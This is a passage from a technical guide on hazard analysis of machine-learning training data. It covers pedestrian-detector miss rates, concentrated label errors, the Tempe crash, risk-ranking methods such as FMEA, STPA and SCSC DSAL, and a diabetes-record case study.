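Within each age group, the F1 score rises with the share, but it also depends on how common the disease is. A model that finds 80 percent of ill patients and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy ones has an F1 score of 0.84 if half the patients are ill, and only 0.59 if a tenth are. Younger patients are usually healthier, which may partly explain their low scores. Disease rates are a less convincing explanation for the older patients' scores in ChestX-ray14, because the model correctly cleared only about 10 percent of those who were healthy.

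*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) tested chest X-ray models trained on data with different proportions of women. The models usually did not perform better on whichever sex was in the majority, which suggests that imbalance was not the only cause of the gap between the sexes. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did better on men at every ratio in one data set, while the trend was reversed in another. Developers could therefore balance the sexes in their training data and still have a gap.

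### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Tests of finished detectors can show who is at risk but not, by themselves, why. In the images that Li and colleagues labelled, darkness raised the miss rate for both adults and children.

| | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |

Children are rare in these data, and their small size gives a detector fewer pixels to work with, so more images of children may close only part of the gap. The night result for children is imprecise because the main set of night images includes only 68 children.

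Li and colleagues found that pedestrian detectors missed light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians at similar rates on average, 30.2 and 29.7 percent. By day, the detectors missed about 17 percent of both men and women, but at night they missed 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men. An analyst who looked at sex and lighting separately would have overlooked this gap.

Models can also perform poorly on common attributes. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people with straight arms than people with a bent elbow, although three quarters of the pedestrians had straight arms. These proportions describe the test images, not the detectors' training data, but straight arms are unlikely to be rare in any collection of street scenes. Perhaps a person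 with both arms down is easier to mistake for a post.

The detectors also did worse on people with their legs together and on people seen from the side. Missing someone seen from the side is particularly dangerous because that person is usually crossing the road.

The miss rate also depends on which part of a person is hidden. At a moderate confidence setting, a hidden ankle or knee raised the miss rate of the detector ALFNet by about 28 percentage points, while a hidden nose raised it by only about 4. Parked cars hide legs, so a data requirement for "partly hidden pedestrians" should specify hidden legs. Otherwise, developers could meet it with images in which only faces are hidden.

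Developers cannot calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users from most driving data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *X-World*, concluded that people with disabilities were absent from large vision data sets. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, make the narrower claim that the well-known driving data sets do not distinguish people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. If no wheelchair users appear in the data, developers need new images, but if some appear under the general label "pedestrian", annotators can find and mark them.

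Liu and colleagues recorded about 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and trained seven detectors on them. The best detector reached an average precision of 49.5 percent, a score that reflects missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The task was harder than a car's because the detectors had to distinguish nine categories, whereas a car should brake for a wheelchair user even if it mistakes the wheelchair for a walker. But the task was also easier because the images had little variety. They were all recorded in one car park on one day, with graduate students playing every part and no actual users of mobility aids.

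More samples may not be enough for some objects. Zhang and colleagues generated 72,000 simulated images that included 25,575 people with canes, and still found that the canes generally went undetected. A cane is long and thin, so it is difficult to pick out at a distance. An analyst could reasonably recommend adding samples for wheelchairs but testing a sharper camera for canes.

### Scattered and concentrated label errors

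Suppose a training data set shows 100,000 pedestrians, 500 of whom use wheelchairs, and annotators have left 300 pedestrians without a bounding box. The overall error rate is the same whichever pedestrians they missed, but the effect on wheelchair users depends heavily on how many of the 300 use wheelchairs.

| | Errors scattered at random | All errors on wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians without a box | 300 of 100,000 (0.3%) | 300 of 100,000 (0.3%) |
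| Wheelchair users without a box | 1 or 2 of 500 (about 0.3%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

Training pushes a detector's confidence towards the share of similar examples that have a label. Nearly all similar examples still have one when the errors are scattered, but only 40 percent of the wheelchair users do when the errors are concentrated. If the detector can tell wheelchair users from other pedestrians, its confidence that they are pedestrians may settle near 40 percent, and a car that ignores boxes below 50 percent would then ignore them.

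Whether this happens depends on how well the model can distinguish the group. Jones and colleagues express the relationship as

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) × P(a | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of label y for image x. For each group a, the formula multiplies the probability of the label within that group by the probability that the image shows a member of that group, and adds the results. With the 300 concentrated errors, a figure clearly in a wheelchair gets a confidence of 0.40. A blurred figure equally likely to be in a wheelchair or not gets 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.70. If the model cannot distinguish the groups at all, every figure gets 0.997. In this idealised case, the detector would become less confident as the car approached and the wheelchair came into clear view.

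Jones and colleagues tested the idea on medical images. They took eleven combinations of a data set and a patient attribute, such as chest X-rays and sex, and randomly relabelled 25 percent of the ill patients in one group as healthy. For each combination, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on the original labels. They also trained separate models to identify the groups, and scored how well they did this from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation).

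The label errors caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy where that score was below 0.9. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy generally fell more for the mislabelled group and was mostly unaffected for the other. Sex was very easy to identify from chest X-rays (scores of at least 0.98) but much harder to identify from retinal photographs (0.64).

The harm appeared even though fewer than half the labels were wrong. In theory, mislabelling a quarter of the ill patients reduces a predicted probability of 60 percent to 45 percent, which is enough to change a borderline patient's diagnosis from "ill" to "healthy". A patient at 95 percent drops to 71 percent and keeps the right diagnosis.

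The cut-off also affects how many pedestrians a detector misses. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, ALFNet missed 7 percent of pedestrians when every box counted and 61 percent when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. The same change raised the miss rate of another detector, Cascade R-CNN, from 1.2 to 10.8 percent. An analyst therefore needs to know the car's cut-off before judging how many label errors are tolerable for a group. Lowering the cut-off would let the car detect some of the wheelchair users it misses, but would also cause more false alarms and unnecessary braking.

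### Outdated values, wrong outlines and inconsistent rules

A recorded value can be correct when someone enters it and wrong by the time it reaches the model. Suppose the detector takes a light-meter reading as an extra input. If the meter on every camera sticks at its noon value, the reading never varies and the model learns nothing from it. If only the meter on the night-shift car sticks, every dark image in the training data has a bright reading. In operation, a dark image with a correct reading is then a combination the model was not trained on, even though the data set contains plenty of night images.

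Video labels can go out of date within seconds. Liu and colleagues first drew boxes around people in every hundredth frame, or about every seven seconds at 15 frames per second, and software moved each box in a straight line between those frames. If a person walked away for half that time and then came back, the box would stay still and the person could be more than four metres outside it. They then corrected the boxes frame by frame. A team that skipped this step would have poor labels for people who stopped or turned around, even if the labels for people who walked steadily were accurate.

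Boxes can also be the wrong size. Intersection over union, the usual measure of how well two boxes match, is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Seen from the side, a wheelchair and its user might be 1.1 metres wide, while a box around the person alone is 0.6 metres wide and equally tall. The intersection over union is then 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55, which passes the common threshold of 0.5, so the person counts as detected. But the car may still plan to pass half a metre too close to the footrests.

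In other cases, each label follows its own data set's rules, but the rules conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that Cityscapes includes a person's bag in the outline of the person, while COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, does not. Cityscapes also puts suitcases and pushchairs into a general "stuff" category. A team that combines the two data sets trains its model on conflicting outlines of people carrying bags. For a car, the pushchair rule is more worrying, because a pushchair often enters the road before the adult pushing it. An analyst can find these conflicts just by reading the two sets of annotation instructions.

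### Label errors in real driving data

Injected errors are easy to control but may not resemble the ones people make. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four widely used data sets to find out. Annotators marked every possible object over three rounds, others drew and checked the boxes, and at least eleven people then judged what each box contained. Experts reviewed samples of the images to estimate how many visible objects were missing from the old and new labels.

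| Data set | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

KITTI's figure is high partly because the count includes areas that its makers had deliberately marked "don't care". When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high, with 80 percent agreement on what they were, missing boxes amounted to 2.4 percent of KITTI's original labels, badly placed boxes to 5.5 percent, and wrong classes to 1.2 percent. An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), found that at least 18 percent of KITTI's pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate.

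Annotators mostly overlooked small, partly hidden or crowded objects, so the labels are least complete for people who are already hard for a detector to find. Children and distant pedestrians are likely examples, although Penquitt and colleagues did not count them separately.

There is some evidence that detectors learn these habits. Three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels had average precisions between 65 and 79 percent when scored against those labels, but only about 27 percent against the new ones. The general-purpose detector Grounding DINO rose from 29 to 39 percent, probably because some detections counted as false alarms were real objects that the original labels had left out. This pattern fits the idea that the other three had learned to ignore what KITTI's annotators ignored. A cleaner test would be to train the same detector twice, once on each set of labels, and compare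 which people each version missed.

Finding such errors automatically is difficult. The usual approach is to run a detector and review the places where it detects an unlabeled object. Reviewing every such detection catches nearly all the errors, but at most about 2 percent of the detections reveal a real error. Penquitt and colleagues got the best results by sorting the detections by the detector's confidence. On KITTI, this found 62 percent of the label errors, and 57 percent of the flagged cases were real errors. More elaborate methods that had done well on artificial errors did worse.

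This approach has a weakness for hazard analysis, because a detector that has learned to ignore wheelchair users will not report them with confidence, so their missing boxes will end up at the bottom of the list. For any group the analyst considers critical, annotators should inspect the images directly. These annotators need to be careful, since *From Label Error Detection to Correction* warns that poor corrections can add more errors than they remove.

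### How far large pretrained models help

Developers now usually take a model already trained on a large general collection (pretraining) and fine-tune it on their own images, rather than starting from random weights. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate but does not correct failures caused by biases in the data set.

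In the simplified detector, fine-tuning on daylight images leaves the weight for glare at its starting value, which pretraining on varied photographs may have made sensible. But the daylight images train the detector to use the shadow, whatever it learned before.

Removing a bias from a well-pretrained model may take surprisingly few samples. In one of the same paper's experiments, training on 64 carefully chosen faces produced a more robust hair-colour classifier than training on all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. An analyst who discovers that every pedestrian has a shadow might therefore ask for a small balanced set before asking for another 10,000 images. However, classifying hair colour is much simpler than finding pedestrians, so the figure of 64 probably does not apply to pedestrian detection.

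Some pretrained detectors can find objects from a written description. The review *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025) reports that one such detector, Grounding DINO, has identified wheelchair users without retraining. A pretrained model may therefore have learned about objects that are missing from the developers' own images.

A detector that identifies some wheelchair users can still miss many, so partial detection does not make the gap safe. On KITTI's new labels, Grounding DINO scored highest of the six detectors tested, at 39 percent, while two others that accept written descriptions scored 24 and 10 percent. Liu and colleagues trained seven COCO-pretrained detectors on mobility aids, and none reached an average precision of 50 percent.

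Large pretrained models therefore seem to reduce the effect of absent attributes more than the effect of shortcuts or concentrated label errors in the fine-tuning data. When developers use such a model, the analyst also has to consider its pretraining data, which the developers often did not collect and may be unable to inspect.

### The Tempe crash

In the Tempe crash, the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). These findings support a different reading from the comparison Ryan Conmy and colleagues drew with their dog example, which makes the crash look like the result of a gap in training data.

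| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
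| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a woman steadily crossing the road as a new object. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits.

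The car had enough time to stop. By a rough calculation, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within those limits, and it was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. It was about 22 metres away when it detected the emergency.

| What went wrong | Kind of fault | Could more training samples have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Unclear | Possibly |
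| Each change discarded the tracking history | Software design | No |
| The software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal of crossing | Software design | No |
| The software suppressed braking for one second | Software design | No |
| Uber had switched off the car maker's own emergency braking | System design | No |
| The operator was looking at her phone | Supervision | No |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Neither the statement of probable cause nor the account of how the software classified the woman mentions training data.

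A data fault is still possible, since a classifier that had seen few people pushing bicycles at night might well switch between labels. But most of the label changes in the timeline came from lidar, a laser sensor, so more photographs of bicycles from the side would not obviously have helped. The NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to a design that did not consider jaywalkers. Uber later ran a simulation with newer software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. The company had changed several parts of the software by then, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from better classification.

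The operator and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests, and Uber trained its operators to watch for them. The company's recordings probably contained many examples, so a check that counted them might have passed. An analyst could have found the problem by applying the guide word "other than" to the path prediction instead of the data, and asking what would happen if a pedestrian crossed somewhere other than at a crosswalk.

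## Rating a data gap and deciding what to do about it

A team that applies guide words to a pedestrian detector's training data can write hundreds of rows, far more than it can act on, so the analyst has to rank them. Safety engineers agree that the ranking should consider the severity of the possible harm, but they disagree about how to treat its likelihood.

### Tracing a gap up to a hazard

The analyst traces each gap to a failure in the functional hazard assessment and gives the gap that failure's severity, so the rating depends on the system. If a self-driving car's training images show no wheelchair users at night, its detector may miss one and the car may kill that person. In a small delivery robot that moves at walking pace, the same gap might lead to a bruise.

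The same gap can also need different ratings in different driving situations. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis assisted by language models, draws on ratings that safety engineers made in workshops for real car projects. It keeps the failure fixed (unrequested drive force) and varies the road layout, weather, visibility, speeds and people nearby. An analyst could do the same for a missed wheelchair user, with one row for a country road at 80 km/h and another for a car park at 10 km/h. The gap would take the worse rating, and the photographers would know to start with country roads.

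### Working down from the hazard

An analyst can also work backwards from the accident with a fault tree, marking at each branch whether all the causes must occur or any one is enough:

- The car hits a wheelchair user on an unlit road if both of these happen:
  - The driver does not brake.
  - The car does not brake, for any of these reasons:
    - The camera and the radar both miss the person.
    - The braking logic holds back.
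    - The brakes fail.

The missing night images affect only the camera. Suppose the camera misses 40 percent of people at night and the radar misses 1 percent. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person 0.4 percent of the time. New images that cut the camera's miss rate to 10 percent would reduce this to 0.1 percent.

But the misses may not be independent. Annotators might label the radar data by looking at the matching camera images, where they cannot see people in the dark. The radar's model would then learn from data with the same gap. If the camera also misses everyone the radar misses, both sensors miss the same 1 percent of people, and better camera images may not help.

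System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws the control loops, and asks when each command would be dangerous to give, to withhold, to give at the wrong time or to stop too soon. The car's software might withhold braking because the detector misses a person, or because the software keeps discarding the person's tracking history, as in the Tempe crash.

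People who build data sets are controllers too. Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA to development processes, including building a training set from clinical records. One hazard they list is data containing features that exist only because a doctor already suspected the illness. A model that relied on such features might be of little use for patients no doctor had suspected of being ill, even if every value in the data were present and correct.

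The two directions tend to find different problems:

| Problem | Bottom-up table | Top-down method |
|---|---|---|
| Every child in the images holds an adult's hand | Likely to find it, through "as well as" | Unlikely to find it unless someone already suspects the data |
| A display shows a power line that ends early | Can reveal it as a new hazard | A fault tree starts from known hazards, so it would not |
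| Software discards a person's track | Outside the table | STPA is likely to find it |
| Camera and radar share a labelling gap | Easy to miss, one row at a time | Likely to find it when the analyst checks for independence |

Abbaspour and colleagues add that STPA generates many scenarios, which are difficult to rank. Rismani and colleagues, for example, link hazards to losses in a yes-or-no table. The table links mislabelled data and unbalanced data to the same four of five losses, so it doesn't show which to fix first.

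There is little evidence on which direction works better in practice. Jatho, Kroll and colleagues (2022) asked 30 practitioners about STPA and FMEA and concluded that the methods could give risk work a suitable structure. However, they collected first reactions, not results from projects. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, observe that practitioners seldom try to anticipate hazards. A team with little time could build the bottom-up table first and then draw fault trees for the two or three worst hazards in it.

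### The dispute over likelihood

Carter and colleagues would add a probability to each row once there are data to estimate it. This would help a team choose between two gaps that could both kill someone. Ryan Conmy and colleagues think it is infeasible to estimate such probabilities for individual patients. For example, a model's overall miss rate of 2 percent does not give the risk for a patient with an unusual history.

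Devoid and Middendorf take a position between the two in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*. They say engineers can sometimes use a tested success rate as a probability, but warn that even a slight change in operating conditions can alter that rate significantly.

A rough calculation for the car shows where the difficulty lies:

collisions per year = encounters × share missed × share of misses that end in a collision

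Suppose a fleet of cars meets 100,000 wheelchair users on unlit roads each year, and one in every 500 misses by the detector ends in a collision. The fleet would have 10 collisions a year if the detector missed 5 percent of these wheelchair users, and 120 if it missed 60 percent.

Traffic surveys can help estimate the number of encounters. The share missed is harder to estimate, because developers who have no images of wheelchair users at night cannot measure it. Carter and colleagues' condition that data must exist therefore rules out many of the missing attributes that worry an analyst most. A few hundred test images would give a usable estimate and cost much less than a training set. Until the team has those images, the analyst should write "unknown" in the cell, because people easily read a blank as "low".

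Car makers avoid part of this problem by rating exposure (how often a car is in the dangerous situation) instead of how often a component fails. *SAFARI* combines exposure with severity and controllability (how easily people can still avoid the harm) into an integrity level. An analyst can estimate exposure to unlit roads without knowing anything about the detector.

### Data Safety Assurance Levels

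The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) offers another approach for when failure rates are missing. Its Data Safety Assurance Level (DSAL) runs from 0 to 4 and sets how rigorous the evidence about the data must be. SCSC states that the DSAL is not a statistical measure of likelihood. Version 3.7 of its guidance (February 2025) assigns the levels as follows, unless a project justifies a different table.

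| Severity | Typical harm | High likelihood | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury to one or two people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | One serious injury | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant | A few serious injuries | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major | One death | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The analyst judges likelihood from five characteristics: how directly a data error leads to an accident, how far the system depends on the data, and how easily people or systems can prevent, detect and correct the error. The analyst uses the lowest of the five judgements as the overall likelihood, because one good barrier can be enough to stop an accident.

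For the missing wheelchair users, the severity is major, a term that means much milder harm on aviation's scale. An error leads directly to an accident, and nobody can correct it in the last second, so those two characteristics are rated high. If the radar also covers the road, dependence on the images is perhaps medium. Since no characteristic is rated lower than that, the result is DSAL 3. Without the radar, it could be DSAL 4. If someone argues that the error is easy to prevent, the rating drops to DSAL 2.

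A single optimistic judgement can therefore lower the level. SCSC guards against this by allowing credit only for barriers that are in place. The analyst should also check that the barrier works for this gap. For example, the radar would not work as a barrier if its labels came from dark camera images.

The level then determines which measures the guidance recommends. For example, checking data against real-world measurements is "recommended" at levels 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at levels 3 and 4.

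Version 4.0, from February 2026, keeps the DSALs. To conform to its first volume, developers must establish and justify DSALs, carry them through each level of the design, and show that they have satisfied them. They must also assess the impact of missing data. The SCSC's advice on how to assign a DSAL is in the second volume, which is informative, so a project can use a different method and still conform.

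### When multiplying scores misleads

Many FMEA tables instead use a risk priority number, which is the product of severity, occurrence and detection scores. Teams usually score each from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means the failure is hard to catch. Schmitt and colleagues include these three scores in their template but give no example values, so the ones below are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
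|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a wheelchair user at night, who dies | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| The detector mistakes wet leaves for a person, and a needless warning light comes on | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |

A team that acts on every product above 100 would fix the warning light and leave the fatal gap alone.

The calculation goes wrong because the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily 3.3 times as bad. If the team renumbered the top severity as 100, the order of severities would stay the same, but the fatal row would score 800 and move to the top. The ranking is a poor guide because it depends on which numbers the team chooses. Multiplying real quantities, such as encounters per year and the share missed, does not have this problem.

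The detection score causes another problem with data gaps. Once an analyst records that night-time wheelchair users are missing, the team knows what to test for, so it may lower the detection score from 9 to 4. The row then moves down the list even though nobody has run the test or collected an image.

Severity-first rules avoid the worst of this. The team sorts the rows by severity and uses the other scores only to break ties. A team that applied such a rule strictly could spend its whole budget on very unlikely causes of death before addressing common serious injuries. A more workable version requires a written decision on every row that describes a potentially fatal hazard, whatever its other scores, and lets the team weigh cost and likelihood for the rest.

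Tables that combine severity and likelihood without multiplying them can also give different risks the same rating. The risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* gives a catastrophe of very low likelihood a score of 3 out of 5, the same as a minor consequence that is almost certain. The SCSC table rates those two cases differently, at DSAL 3 and DSAL 1, but it gives DSAL 2 to both one death at low likelihood and one serious injury at high likelihood.

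### Repairing the data

Collecting the missing samples is the obvious treatment, but it can fail even when the team collects the required number. Suppose the team films ten wheelchair users on one dark road and spreads the video frames across the training and test sets. The detector can then pass the test by recognising those ten people on that road. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of mapping data in which performance dropped significantly once the training and test sets no longer shared locations. The team should therefore reserve some roads and some people entirely for testing.

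Synthetic images are useful for scenes that are unsafe to stage, such as a child running in front of a car, but they can be unrealistic. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest generating scenes with dangerous shadows and adding them to the test set as evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. Such a test measures how the detector handles generated shadows, which may be easier or harder than real ones. It would be safer to train on the generated images and test the detector on real ones, even if there are only a few dozen.

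The team has to find incorrect labels before it can correct them, and random checks can miss a dangerous cluster of errors. In the data set of 100,000 pedestrians described earlier, 300 of the 500 wheelchair users have no box. A random check of 1,000 pedestrians would include about five wheelchair users, three of them without a box. The error rate would be 0.3 percent, and a reviewer might well approve the data. A check of 100 wheelchair users would find about 60 errors, but someone would first have to search the images for wheelchair users.

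### Protecting the system from the gap

When engineers cannot improve the data enough, they can add a requirement to another part of the system. They might limit the car's speed on unlit roads so that it can stop within the radar's reliable range. If that range is 25 metres, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², the limit is about 48 km/h. On wet leaves, where the car might brake at only 3 m/s², it would need about 36 metres to stop from that speed. Someone therefore has to test the new requirement's assumptions too. The engineers should also record that the requirement compensates for a data gap, or a later team may remove what looks like an arbitrary speed limit.

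The manufacturer could instead narrow the operational design domain to exclude the condition, for example by switching off automatic braking after sunset, which the car can calculate from the date and its position. This calculation does not cover tunnels, and a driver may forget that the function is off. Switching it off also removes some protection, because a detector that finds only half the pedestrians at night would still save some of them. If the car has an attentive driver, it may be safer to leave the function on and tell the driver about its limits, but a driverless car should not operate in those conditions at all.

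Run-time monitoring lets the car respond when its surroundings no longer resemble the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues list three signals that can be used without knowing the correct answer: a shift in the model's internal representations, a fall in its confidence, and an alarm from a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs. Confidence is a poor signal for a missed person because the model may produce no box for that person, and therefore no confidence score. A wheelchair user on an ordinary sunny street also may not make the image as a whole look unfamiliar.

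False alarms also limit monitoring. At ten frames per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary frames raises 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several flagged frames in a row before the monitor raises an alarm, but each additional frame delays the response by a tenth of a second.

Devoid and Middendorf also recommend guardrails, usually software that blocks outputs outside set limits. Guardrails work well against absurd outputs, such as a pedestrian ten metres tall, but they can't catch a missed pedestrian, because there is no output to block.

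Relying on a human as the safeguard costs little and is easy to write into a table, but it assumes that the person notices the failure and has time to act. A driver who takes two seconds to react at 60 km/h needs about 61 metres to stop on a damp road, compared with 36 for the automatic system. In an early edition of its guidance, SCSC warned that data had become so large and complex that users were increasingly unlikely to spot errors in it. A missing attribute is even harder to notice, because the system stays silent, just as it does on an empty road. An analyst who lists a human as the safeguard should be able to say what that person would see and how many seconds they would have left to act.

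### Accepting what remains

Some gaps will stay open. SCSC's version 3.7 allows a team to accept a risk at DSAL 0 if reducing it further would cost too much, and calls for a justification for accepting anything higher. It also lists transferring the risk as an option, for instance through insurance, which changes who pays for the harm but doesn't protect the person in the road.

Recording a gap does not reduce its risk, so someone with the authority to act must read the record. Devoid and Middendorf refer any risk that remains after treatment to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who reassess or accept it. Those engineers can also add up the risks from separate gaps. Twenty gaps that each contribute one fatal collision in ten years may look tolerable individually, but together they contribute two a year.

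### When to repeat the analysis

A treatment is itself a change, so Devoid and Middendorf return to hazard identification once they have verified it. In version 4.0, SCSC added a principle that developers must maintain all its other principles through every change, reuse, redeployment and new purpose. Not every change calls for the whole analysis again. For the car, a reasonable division would be:

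| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New images or labels, followed by retraining | Effects on the model, and tests for every severe row |
| Sale in a new country | The search for gaps, starting with the guide words |
| Removal of the radar to save money | Every rating that gave the radar credit |
| A higher speed limit for the function | Severity, stopping distances and the data requirements that depend on them |
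| New kinds of road user, such as electric scooters | The search for absent attributes |
| An accident or near miss | The trace from that event down to the data |

Removing the radar is the easiest of these to overlook, because the training data set stays the same while the danger of its gaps increases. The data team may not hear about the decision unless the record of each rating lists the parts of the car that the rating relies on.

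Frequent retraining makes the analysis harder to repeat. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers collect a deployed model's errors, relabel those samples, retrain the model and release it again. A team that does this every week cannot hold a workshop each time. For medical devices that use machine learning, ISO advises developers to set acceptance criteria while they are still working out the concept. A car maker could similarly fix a minimum detection rate for each severe row in advance, then block any release that falls below one and reconvene the analysts. The flywheel also corrects only errors that someone or something has flagged, so the team still needs to schedule a search for conditions that have never produced a report.

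## A case study on patient records

Published hazard analyses of real training data are rare. Ryan Conmy and colleagues carried one out on the records of people with type 2 diabetes, a lifelong condition in which blood sugar can rise too high. Many of these people also have high blood pressure, and having both makes heart attacks and strokes more likely. The team was developing a model to help clinicians decide which patients needed treatment for high blood pressure.

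The records came from Connected Bradford, a database of health records from a city in northern England. The training data set had more than 42,000 rows, each describing a patient's visit, and more than 14,000 features, such as test results and observations. For a typical feature, more than half the values were missing, because clinics record different things and patients skip appointments.

### Two ways to harm a patient

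The model takes a patient's most recent data and predicts a high or low risk of hypertension, for instance over the next six months. It also provides an explanation of the prediction but does not recommend a treatment. The clinician talks to the patient, weighs the prediction against what they learn, and decides whether to treat.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues identify two hazards:

- **False positive.** The model rates a low-risk patient as high-risk, and the clinician prescribes medication the patient does not need. Side effects range from dizziness, headaches and coughing to angio-oedema, a swelling that can block the airway.
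- **False negative.** The model rates a high-risk patient as low-risk, and the patient goes without treatment. A heart attack or stroke may follow.

Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues rate the false positive as severe and the false negative as catastrophic in their slides, *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor*. The clinician can overrule either prediction, but a false negative is probably harder to catch. Clinicians have more reason to check a prediction when a patient is about to start a new medicine than when the result is reassuring.

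### From 14,000 features to one

The team found a use for eight guide words. Applying them to every feature would have produced about 112,000 combinations, so the team cut the number of features first:

1. They kept the 20 most frequently recorded features related to type 2 diabetes.
2. They deleted duplicate and mistyped records.
3. They filled the blanks by bagged-tree imputation, which uses a collection of decision trees to estimate each missing value from the patient's other values.
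4. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that features with large numbers would not dominate.
5. They trained several kinds of model and combined them into an ensemble.
6. They ranked the features by their importance to the predictions and checked that the ranking was medically plausible.

Body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, ranked first. The published part of the hazard analysis therefore concentrates on BMI.

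The team warns that some of the other features may be effects of hypertension rather than early signs of it. A model that relies on such features can score well on old records but be of little help with a patient whose blood pressure has only begun to rise.

### The published table, row by row

The published extract has six rows. This version shortens the wording but keeps each entry in its original column.

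| Guide word | Deviation in the data | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No samples from an ethnic group | Few or no members of the group were patients | Inadequate training and verification for a group with a higher genetic risk |
| Part of | Some BMI values are missing | Clinics record BMI inconsistently | Imputation biases the model, which performs poorly at high or low BMI |
| More | Too many patients with a high BMI | Most patients examined had a high BMI | Less accurate predictions for patients with a low BMI |
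| More | Too many patients from one ethnic group | The model over-diagnoses patients from other groups | A group genetically prone to hypertension dominates the data |
| Early, and more | BMI values are out of date | Nobody updated the database, or the sample came from the wrong part of the patient's history | The model underestimates the risk |
| Instead | BMI is no longer the most important feature for some patients | The model performs unusually | Wrong prediction |

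The "no" row describes an absent attribute. This is relevant to an analysis of BMI because the same BMI can mean different things in different groups. British guidance, for example, uses lower BMI thresholds for people of South Asian family background. The suggested mitigations are an expert review of the database, a discussion with the patient, and showing the clinician similar patients from the training data. Showing similar patients is a weak mitigation here because the data contain no patients from the missing group.

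"Part of" covers missing values. The team recommends bagged-tree imputation for the existing records and better recording of BMI in future ones.

The remedy in the first "more" row is to choose training samples from across the whole BMI range. This matters more than the row suggests because clinicians are also less likely to suspect hypertension in a thin patient, so the model and the clinician meant to catch its errors may fail on the same patients.

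The second "more" row seems to have its cause and effect swapped, because a trained model's over-diagnosis cannot cause an imbalance in the data it learned from. In the right order, a group prone to hypertension dominates the data, so the model overestimates the risk for everyone else and produces false positives. An engineer who followed the printed order would start by investigating the model instead of checking which patients are in the database.

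The effect in the "early" row depends on whether patients lost or gained weight before diagnosis. If the records show a BMI of 35 for patients whose BMI had fallen to 30 by diagnosis, the model associates hypertension with 35 and underestimates the risk at 30, which is the effect listed in the row. But if patients' BMI had risen from 27 to 32, the model associates hypertension with 27 and overestimates the risk for people whose current BMI is 27. The remedy, choosing records from close to the diagnosis, works in both cases.

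The "instead" row describes the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the data. A data deviation for this guide word might be a clinic entering weight in the BMI field. A patient weighing 45 kilograms would then appear to have a BMI of 45, which indicates severe obesity.

Only two of the six effects indicate which hazard would follow. "Less accurate" and "wrong prediction" could lead to either hazard, so an analyst could not assign a severity to those rows without further work.

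The team found no meaning for the guide word "as well as". They could have used it to ask what usually accompanies a high BMI in these records. If nearly all the heavier patients attended one hospital clinic, the model might learn the clinic's practices instead of the effect of weight.

### Why values go missing

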